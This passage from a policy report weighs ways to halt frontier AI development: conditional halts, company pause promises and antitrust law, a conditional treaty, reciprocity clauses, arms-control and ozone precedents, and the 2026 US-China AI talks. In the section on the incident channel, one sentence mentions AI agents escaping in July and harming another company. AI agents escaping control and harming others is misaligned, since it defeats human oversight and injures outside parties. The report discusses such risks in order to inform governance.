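If one country makes its halt credibly conditional on the other's, the other can no longer race alone. Suppose the United States halts but will resume as soon as it finds that China is still racing. China then has to choose between both countries halting and both racing. Both halting is better in every version of the game above, with a loss of 0 instead of 15 to 40. A conditional halt can therefore work even in the prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional one fails.

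The condition would deter China only if the United States could detect secret racing before China had won, and only if China believed that the United States would resume. A government that had stopped out of fear of extinction might prefer to stay stopped, as it would with p = 0.4 in the game, so a clause that made resumption automatic would be more believable than a threat.

Making a halt conditional on others halting also gives everyone a reason to wait. The 20/20 condition in the middle-power plan has this drawback. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

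### Promises between companies

AI companies have made or discussed several promises of this kind. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter does not define which projects qualify or what counts as close. That leaves OpenAI to decide whether the trigger has been met.

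Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism in June 2026 was also conditional. According to Fudan University, the company wanted frontier developers in several countries to suspend work together, subject to effective verification.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was the first. The heads of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

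Amodei argues that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because slowing any further would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In the November essay, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The evaluators, from groups such as METR, would have access similar to an employee's and would check whether a company was keeping its commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator inside Anthropic also cannot see whether OpenAI has stopped, so a promise to stop if rivals do needs evaluators at every rival, including the Chinese ones.

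Such a promise may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output without considering its benefits, while they judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm. Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

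| How companies pause | Who judges that a model is dangerous | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each pauses by its own choice | The company or its evaluators | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails a test | A third party they hire | Considerable |
| Each signs separately with the same auditor, who tells them all to pause when one model fails | The auditor | Uncertain, though a court might apply the rule of reason |
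| A law requires them to pause | Whoever the law appoints | None |

The more precisely a company states what it will do if the others stop, the more its promise reassures its rivals, but the more it also resembles an illegal agreement.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this proves the companies knew the antitrust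 risk and went ahead. General support for "pacing" may be too vague to count as an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to avoid anything more specific.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, although many would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says in advance how it views a planned agreement. One recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that an earlier Supreme Court decision allows regulators to weigh safety against lost competition. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, is more optimistic and thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

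A legal duty to pause would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a law and not conspiring. It would also suit the companies, which, according to Fortune (2026), want the same rules for everyone at the same time. But the American law would not cover Chinese companies, so it would not meet the condition that matters most to Amodei.

Researchers could also make the promise themselves. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests a survey of what would make researchers willing to act, followed by a pledge to halt work if a set condition is met. Signing the pledge would show more commitment than signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, because signatories would accept a personal sacrifice. Someone would still have to verify that the condition had been met and that the other signatories had stopped working.

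### A treaty that binds only near a danger point

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, would make the halt depend on how dangerous AI models are as well as on what other countries do. Its *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* builds on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended in 2024, which take effect when an AI system shows a capability that developers have agreed is a red line. The United States and China would sign at the start, but the treaty would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to threaten the whole world.

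A 2025 article in the South China Morning Post argues that this solves two problems. Neither country has to fear that regulation will give the other an advantage, because both are bound. They also don't have to agree on whether dangerous AI is two years away or ten, since nothing happens until it is close.

In the game, governments that would now race regardless could promise to halt once p and q have risen enough. They would give up little today by promising this. But the prize may grow along with the danger. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while W doubles from 20 to 40, racing against a halted rival is still the better choice (20 < 32). Governments would then be most tempted to break the treaty just as it began to require a halt, so they would need inspections and penalties in place well before that.

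Under the proposal, AI safety institutes would verify the trigger by deciding when the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which introduces the full study, *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The institutes already had an international network in 2025, but it did not include China, and the newspaper article calls for China to join. Control over computing power would make developers cooperate.

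However, most of these institutes belong to governments, and a finding of danger would shut down the most valuable work of each government's own companies. The signatories would have to settle in advance what happens if the American institute sees an unacceptable risk and the Chinese one does not. CAISI and DeepSeek could not agree within six months on how far behind a single model was, even though no treaty depended on the answer.

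The institutes would also need access to models during training, because a system can become dangerous inside a company before any outsider sees it. The Existential Risk Observatory warns that another breakthrough like the transformer might allow AGI after only a few months of training, and concludes that the rules must be in place beforehand. That is right, but such a breakthrough could also make a model dangerous between two rounds of tests.

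### National laws that lapse

A country can also write the condition into its own law. A reciprocity clause could keep a halt from taking effect until China had adopted a comparable one. The country would give up nothing in the meantime, but no developer would have to stop either, so this is close to a treaty-first plan. An expiry clause would let the halt begin at once and lapse on a fixed date unless others had followed, which would limit what the country can lose.

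Neither of Sanders's bills has such a clause for the American restrictions, and the March bill applies reciprocity only to chip exports.

Congress has passed a reciprocity clause before, in a 1992 law that barred American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which freed the United States to resume, but it chose not to. Such a clause suits nuclear tests because seismometers can detect most of them from abroad, whereas an AI training run produces no comparable signal.

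A vaguer condition is easier to dispute. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. European governments never agreed that the others had done enough, and the target stayed at 20%. "Comparable" would be at least as contentious for AI, because a cap on training compute means little unless you know how efficient the training methods are.

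An expiry date could keep the halt shorter than the American lead, in line with Amodei's limit. If China is eight months behind and continues at 0.7 of its earlier pace, a three-month halt would use up about two months of the lead, and a one-year halt would use up all of it. But measurements of the lead vary too much to choose a date with confidence. A six-month halt would leave a comfortable margin if China is eight months behind, but none if it is three months behind, as Raschka's index suggests.

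A short halt also gives China little time to respond. Three months is hardly enough to pass a law, let alone admit inspectors. Congress could instead extend the halt in stages, for example once if China registers its large data centers and again if it then stops its largest training runs. Whether the halt ends by default matters, because a ban that expires unless Congress votes to renew it can lapse through inaction, as the federal ban on assault weapons did in 2004.

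The halting government would verify the trigger itself, probably by having the President certify what intelligence agencies had found. This is quick and needs no foreign consent, but satellites and spies can miss training inside an ordinary data center. It also gives the President a lot of discretion to declare that China was cheating in order to resume development, or to overlook evidence of cheating in order to keep the halt in place. Congress could require a second opinion from a technical body such as CAISI, though CAISI would have no right to enter a Chinese data center either.

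## What past cases show about restraint by one state

No country has halted frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence on whether rivals would follow. But governments have stopped testing, making or selling other dangerous things before their rivals did. Bidgood and Revill (2026) compare three such cases from the United States and the Soviet Union in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They find that one-sided steps can draw a response, though often late and in a different form from the one the first mover wanted.

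### The nuclear test halt of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing, having just finished a large series of tests. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether cheating could be detected, so he and the British prime minister arranged with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for scientists to study the question. In August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests while the three governments negotiated a ban. All three then hurried to complete more tests, and the joint halt took effect in early November.

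The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspections. Time magazine reported in 1959 that the American Defense Department and Atomic Energy Commission disliked it because it held up research on compact weapons with less fallout, but Eisenhower overruled them. Treaty negotiations stalled over inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that foreign inspectors would find out how greatly it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

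On August 30, 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It held 59 tests that year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and the United States resumed testing two weeks after the first of them. Soviet engineers must have prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. An AI company could probably restart training even faster, since its chips would be running existing models throughout a halt and could switch back.

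In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept testing underground for decades. The collapse of the halt also did lasting damage to trust. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that officials under President Ronald Reagan remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again".

### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

Those officials had to respond to another Soviet halt in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests from August 6 until the end of the year and offered to extend the halt if the United States stopped too. He extended it several times, to about 19 months in all, during which the United States held more than 20 tests.

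Bidgood and Revill give several reasons why the United States refused. American officials thought a test ban without verification was worthless, and they saw the offer as propaganda, partly because Gorbachev announced it on television a day after telling Reagan privately. The United States was also developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had nearly finished modernizing its own. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had completed their tests and that a joint halt would keep the Americans from catching up.

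Chinese leaders could say much the same about an American proposal to halt AI, unless the United States had already stopped and let them catch up.

An offer of better verification did not change Reagan's decision to keep testing. In December 1985, Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, a large concession after decades of Soviet refusals. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, but later that month Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

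The halt in Soviet nuclear tests became harder for Gorbachev to defend at home. He twice went on television to reassure citizens who had written that it endangered the country, according to a report in the Reagan Library. In December 1986, a secret paper for the Communist Party's Central Committee (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986) argued that the halt had been politically valuable but that continuing it might harm Soviet security. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test.

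Gorbachev had more success with the American public and Congress. Cortright (2025) recounts in *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* that campaigners took three months to collect over a million signatures for a joint halt. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, though the Senate did not agree. Christopher Paine, who worked on the measure, explains in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that he made it reciprocal to avoid the usual charge of "unilateral disarmament".

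The two governments also began talks on testing in 1986, measured each other's explosions in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground blasts. This was a modest result for 19 months of restraint. It also poses a problem for supporters of an American AI ban, because Soviet restraint worked partly through American voters and legislators, who could openly oppose their own government. An American halt would have much less chance of influencing Beijing through public opinion than a Chinese halt would have of influencing Washington.

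### The matching nuclear cuts of 1991

A one-sided step got a much quicker response six years later. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its short-range nuclear weapons on land, remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert, whatever the Soviet Union did. On October 5, Gorbachev announced similar measures.

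Conditions for restraint by one state were unusually good. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a major arms treaty in July and cooperated against Iraq, and both had completed their nuclear build-ups. The Soviet Union was nearly bankrupt and needed the savings. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoned him before speaking in public. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush want the weapons in safer storage, so he gained something even without a Soviet response.

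The two governments never turned these cuts into a binding agreement, and no treaty limits short-range nuclear weapons today. Parallel steps can be very fast when both sides already want to reduce the same thing, but the American and Chinese governments both want more of the frontier AI development that a halt would stop.

### The 1992 law and the test-ban treaty

In the same speech, Gorbachev announced a new one-year halt to nuclear testing. This halt was easier for him than the first because protests in Kazakhstan had already closed the main Soviet test site (von Hippel, 2019, *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*) and the Soviet Union had held its last test a year earlier. France suspended its tests in 1992, which apparently surprised its military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021).

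Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to match the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Bush opposed it, so its sponsors attached it to a spending bill that included money for his home state of Texas. After a 68–26 vote in the Senate, he reluctantly signed the legislation on October 2. Supporters of an AI ban might consider this tactic if they face a President who opposes it, but they would need enough votes in Congress.

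Section 507 of *Public Law 102-377* (1992), which contained the reciprocity clause that would later have let the United States resume testing, also stopped all American tests for nine months. It then allowed at most 15 until September 1996, mainly to check new safety features. The President had to give Congress a plan for achieving an international ban by the same date. Neither Sanders bill combines a short unconditional halt with a deadline for diplomacy in this way.

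The United States never carried out the 15 tests. In 1993 the nuclear weapons laboratories asked for all of them, but Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary was not convinced they were necessary. Von Hippel, who attended the meeting, recalls one laboratory director saying, in effect, that they could accept a halt if they got as much money for not testing. President Bill Clinton sided with O'Leary, and the government paid for supercomputers, giant lasers and other ways to check warheads without exploding them. The laboratories kept their budgets and much of their work, so they had less reason to fight the ban.

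Clinton warned that if another country tested, he would prepare to resume testing and ask Congress for permission. China tested that October and seven more times by July 1996, and France held six tests before stopping permanently. The United States, Russia and Britain did not resume. China and France signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it opened in September 1996, five years after Gorbachev's second halt. The first movers' patience succeeded, but China and France had used the time to finish their own programs. In AI, those extra years might matter more than the eventual signature.

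The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is still not in force. Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach the required consensus, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). The treaty takes effect only if all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear technology ratify it. The US Senate refused in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban and worried about the reliability of American warheads. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but nine of the 44 had not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, though it remains a signatory.

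Countries have almost entirely stopped testing nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea held six tests between 2006 and 2017. Cortright describes a network of 321 monitoring stations that can detect explosions, though it is less reliable for very small ones. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes an American intelligence chief who said in 2019 that Russia was probably not observing a complete ban. When President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new tests, Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would test if the United States did. Neither country had tested a year later.

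### Biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. He said the United States would destroy its stocks, do only defensive research, and support a British proposal for a treaty. The decision was about as unconditional as possible, since Nixon asked for nothing in return and seems to have held no talks with Moscow beforehand.

The United States also gave up little military advantage by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's scientific advisers had concluded that these weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use on the battlefield, and the country already had a large nuclear arsenal to deter attacks. American field tests had shown that biological weapons could work on a large scale, but many poorer countries could also acquire them, so a worldwide ban would favor a country with better weapons. The administration kept its chemical weapons,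 which it considered more useful.

The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. By August 1970, American diplomats saw signs that it was changing its position, and a year later the two governments submitted identical drafts. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. Judged by how quickly a treaty followed, this is the most successful case here.

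But the two governments had removed much of what was useful in the British draft. Britain had wanted the UN Secretary-General to investigate complaints. Under the final treaty, complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and there are no routine inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, and the whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

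American openness did not stop the Soviet military from breaking the treaty. The United States reported on the destruction of its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted laboratory. But Bidgood and Revill quote a senior Russian academic's later judgment that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Giving up the weapons had still helped persuade Soviet diplomats to sign the treaty.

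This may be the most worrying precedent for a halt to AI research. A large data center is easier to find than a germ laboratory, but a team working on better training methods can look like any other group of programmers, much as weapons scientists looked like vaccine developers. An American halt might persuade China to sign a ban on such research, but inspectors would still have to find out whether the research had stopped.

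### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Sweden had announced a similar ban slightly earlier, and Canada and Norway also acted, so a small group of countries moved first, rather than one acting alone.

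Spray cans accounted for roughly half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could replace the gas cheaply with butane or a hand pump. The European Community, the other large producer, responded weakly, capping production capacity and cutting CFC use in sprays by 30%. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew. The early bans delayed that growth, but for almost a decade they did not lead the European Community to adopt similar restrictions.

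In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer, came out in favor of international limits. The domestic ban and the threat of further rules had given the industry, which once opposed controls, a reason to want a treaty. American companies expected more regulation at home and did not want to face it alone while European companies kept selling.

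If Congress seriously threatened to halt American AI developers, they might likewise lobby much harder for an agreement that also bound Chinese developers. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, while a halted AI developer would have less obvious products to turn to. It could sell existing models and specialized systems, but these might not replace the profits its investors expect, even if they were worth a lot.

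Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, nine years after the American ban. It was to take effect once at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined, which took less than 16 months. Any one country on a list can block the test-ban treaty, and nine still do, but the protocol had no such rule. The first version only required countries to halve CFC production, but governments soon strengthened it to a nearly complete phase-out.

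Members of the Montreal Protocol also had to stop buying CFCs, and later some products containing CFCs, from non-members. They then had to stop selling CFCs to non-members. Countries that stayed out therefore risked losing both markets and supplies. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created, so the trade limits may not have been enough by themselves.

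Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good, partly because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again. Illegal AI training runs can't be detected by sampling the air.

### Landmines

In October 1992, Congress stopped American exports of antipersonnel mines for a year, and it later extended the ban. The United States was selling few mines by then, and its own army could keep using them. Other exporters, including France, Germany and Britain, announced their own limits over the next few years, and even Russia and China restricted exports of some types.

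An export ban on anti-personnel mines was much easier for other states to copy than a ban on the mines themselves. After UN talks produced only weak rules on the use of mines, Canada's foreign minister invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed it there. The treaty took effect in March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it.

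The United States, whose export ban had helped start the process, did not sign, because the other governments refused to make exceptions for Korea and for some US anti-tank systems. Russia and China also stayed out. Many armies still destroyed their stocks under the treaty, and for years the United States observed most of its terms without joining. The treaty is the best precedent for a coalition of middle powers, which can evidently write a strong treaty quickly if it does not wait for the great powers.

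The limits of the Mine Ban Treaty became clear after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a huge scale. The United States agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they did not want to give up a weapon that Russia was using. The partial ban on mines had still saved many lives, but a partial ban on superintelligence might save nobody if a country outside the ban built superintelligence.

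### Comparing the cases

The times in the table run from the first mover's step to the signing of an agreement, or to the nearest equivalent.

| Case | First mover and interim measure | Time to an agreement | Whether rivals followed and complied | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Soviet Union halts tests | 5 years, for a partial ban | US and Britain joined; Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | Other countries can detect most tests from abroad |
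| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union halts tests for 19 months | No joint halt; 5 years to ratify older limits | US refused | The halt affected a military program, not a leading industry |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | US withdraws most of them | 8 days to a matching pledge; no treaty | Soviet Union followed, without binding limits | Both sides wanted fewer of the weapons |
| Nuclear tests, 1991–92 | Soviet Union, France and then the US halt tests | 5 years; treaty still not in force | China and France tested until 1996, then stopped | Computers could replace much of the testing |
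| Biological weapons, 1969 | US renounces them and destroys its stocks | 2.4 years | Soviet Union signed, then cheated on a large scale | The first mover saw little use for them |
| CFCs, 1978 | US and a few others ban most sprays | 9 years | Europe followed slowly; compliance later very good | Cheap substitutes existed |
| Landmines, 1992 | US halts exports | 5 years | Many states joined; US, Russia and China did not | A partial ban still saves lives |

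The clearest pattern is that the state that acted first gave up little. Nixon renounced a weapon his advisers thought nearly useless, and Gorbachev's second test halt came after he had lost his main test site. His first, in 1985, began right after a series of tests, when stopping required little sacrifice, and ended once it had become a burden. Halting frontier AI would require the United States to give up far more than any step in the table did, so history gives little reason to expect a government to do it. If one did, its sincerity would be harder to doubt. Bidgood and Revill recommend that states seeking a response choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, but none of these cases shows how a rival would respond to a sacrifice this large.

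Rivals also responded more readily when their own programs had leveled off. Bidgood and Revill doubt that one-sided nuclear steps would work well today because the nuclear powers are modernizing their arsenals. By the same reasoning, now is a bad time for one state to go first in restraining AI, because companies in both countries are building data centers as fast as they can. Arms build-ups eventually slow, but AI might become dangerous before investment in it slows.

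Verification mattered more for compliance than for getting rivals to respond. Reagan refused to stop nuclear testing even when Gorbachev offered inspections. On compliance, the worst violation was of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and offered the most to gain from cheating, while monitors can detect most nuclear tests and CFC emissions. The landmine treaty worked fairly well for years without inspectors, probably because a secret stock of mines could not give a country a decisive advantage, whereas a secret lead in AI might.

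Only one of these cases really tests trade pressure, and it also involved cheap substitutes and money for poorer countries, so it is hard to say how much the trade pressure contributed. Substitutes appear in more of the cases. American nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, precise conventional weapons reduced the need for short-range nuclear ones, and simulations replaced many tests. A government that wants AI companies to accept a halt should probably consider what their staff and chips would do instead.

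A treaty's legal status is a poor guide to how states behave. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention while it was in force, and almost every state observes the test-ban treaty, which has never entered into force. Threats to resume testing were also unreliable. The Soviet Union declared itself free to test in April 1986 but waited ten more months, and Clinton did not carry out his warning to China. A rival might therefore doubt that a state would end its conditional AI halt if the rival kept racing. The cases also don't clearly support Hoel's fear that restraint weakens the leading state's negotiating position, since China and France eventually signed the test ban without winning the right to continue testing.

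### How far the comparison goes

Seven cases is a very small sample, and four of them involve the same two countries and the same kind of weapon. The cases are also not independent, because the failure of 1961 influenced the refusal of 1985, and Gorbachev's first halt helped build the American campaign that won in 1992. Bidgood and Revill warn that their three cases do not support general conclusions.

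The cases here were also chosen because they are famous, and they are usually famous because something came of them. Historians write less about less successful steps. In 2019 Russia said it would not deploy certain medium-range missiles unless the United States did, but that moratorium has since ended because Russia received no matching promise. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests with missiles launched from the ground. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that December, but there is still no binding agreement. A list with more cases like these would make first moves look less effective.

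Even in the successful cases, one state's restraint was only one cause of the agreement that followed, and some of these agreements might have come without it. Britain had proposed a biological weapons treaty before Nixon acted, scientists reported the ozone hole two years before the Montreal Protocol, and the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991.

### What each camp can claim

Past cases offer some support for a national ban. One country's restraint has repeatedly put an issue on the agenda, and domestic rules can lead an industry to advocate international ones. In 1992, Congress forced an unwilling President to halt nuclear testing, and a test-ban treaty followed within four years. But these cases don't show that a rival usually follows soon, or that any country has won a response by giving up something as valuable as frontier AI.

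The best evidence for bilateral-first plans is how quickly Washington and Moscow acted once both leaders wanted to. They agreed on the text of a biological weapons treaty in about two years and matched each other's nuclear cuts in eight days. But each began with one side acting alone, and the biological weapons treaty was reached quickly but without inspections. This supports talking privately to Beijing before announcing anything, and insisting on verification even if it delays the signing.

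Advocates of a coalition can cite the Ottawa landmine treaty as evidence that a coalition can move quickly, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone as evidence that it can put pressure on outsiders. Only the Montreal Protocol resembles what they need, because a halt to AI must eventually include the great powers, and the ozone coalition included the United States from the start. None of these cases shows middle powers forcing a superpower to stop something it considered vital.

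Scientists' work on nuclear test halts supports the case for preparing before asking anyone to halt. Eisenhower joined the 1958 halt only after experts had studied how to detect tests. During Gorbachev's first halt, an American environmental group arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, while the two governments were still arguing about whether inspection was possible. These private experts did useful work on verification before the governments had agreed to halt, but they needed the Soviet government's permission to place their instruments.

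## Whether an agreement could be reached and verified in time

Most of the agreements that followed earlier acts of restraint took years to reach, and AI might become dangerous sooner than that. Both camps face this deadline. Treaty-first plans need American and Chinese negotiators to finish before then, and national-first plans need Congress to finish before then.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

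Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

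Xi then made a state visit to Washington, during which the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, so the title doesn't mean the talks are specifically about ASI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

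The incident channel is still mostly an idea. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and nobody has explained what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The escape of OpenAI's agents in July might not have qualified as an incident, since their known victim was another American company. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

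The two leaders wanted different things from the talks. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should cooperate on AI "rather than guard against each other", prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. The remark about guarding was presumably aimed at American export controls. In the same account, Trump called AI a matter of humanity's future and favored more cooperation. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that he also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

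It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Two weeks later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had happened or reported any result. Officials may count as the exchange their conversations around the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue.

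By the American account, the Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding on military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second promise is much weaker than the first, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small operation. The official Chinese account reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no agreement on military use (Yang and Wang, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). Such accounts are short, so the omission doesn't prove that Xi disagreed. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

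The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development. They have not capped training or registered their chips with each other, and they have not promised to discuss either step. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead.

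### China's stated position

Chinese officials say they want global rules, made mainly at the United Nations. When a reporter asked in September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China supports the UN as the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

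In November another spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI and to drawing lines by ideology, according to Zeng's (2026) *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. She was answering a question about a supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. A halt that two governments design and then enforce by denying chips to everyone else would also be fairly closed and exclusive. China might accept it as a founder with a veto, but its diplomats would probably want the UN involved early, which would slow negotiations.

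Xi's phrase about human control could support a ban on superintelligence. It could equally support continued development by any company that believes its systems are under control, which every frontier developer believes or claims. Abiri suggests discussing something more concrete next, namely what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An incident channel, by contrast, is useful only after something has gone wrong.

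### How far along MIRI's path this is

If Beijing shares Bessent's reading of the Shenzhen understanding, it covers part of the joint declaration in the first of MIRI's six stages. The incident channel would cover part of the second stage once it is staffed.

The harder parts of both stages are missing, including the promise on AI-driven cyberattacks, the yearly disclosures about each country's best systems, and notice of large training runs. The disclosures and notices would matter most for a later halt because inspectors could check them.

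The two sides took four months to go from agreeing to talk to agreeing to open a channel. That is quick for diplomacy, but each step so far has required both sides to give up almost nothing, so the pace is a poor guide to how long a limit on training would take.

### How long agreements take

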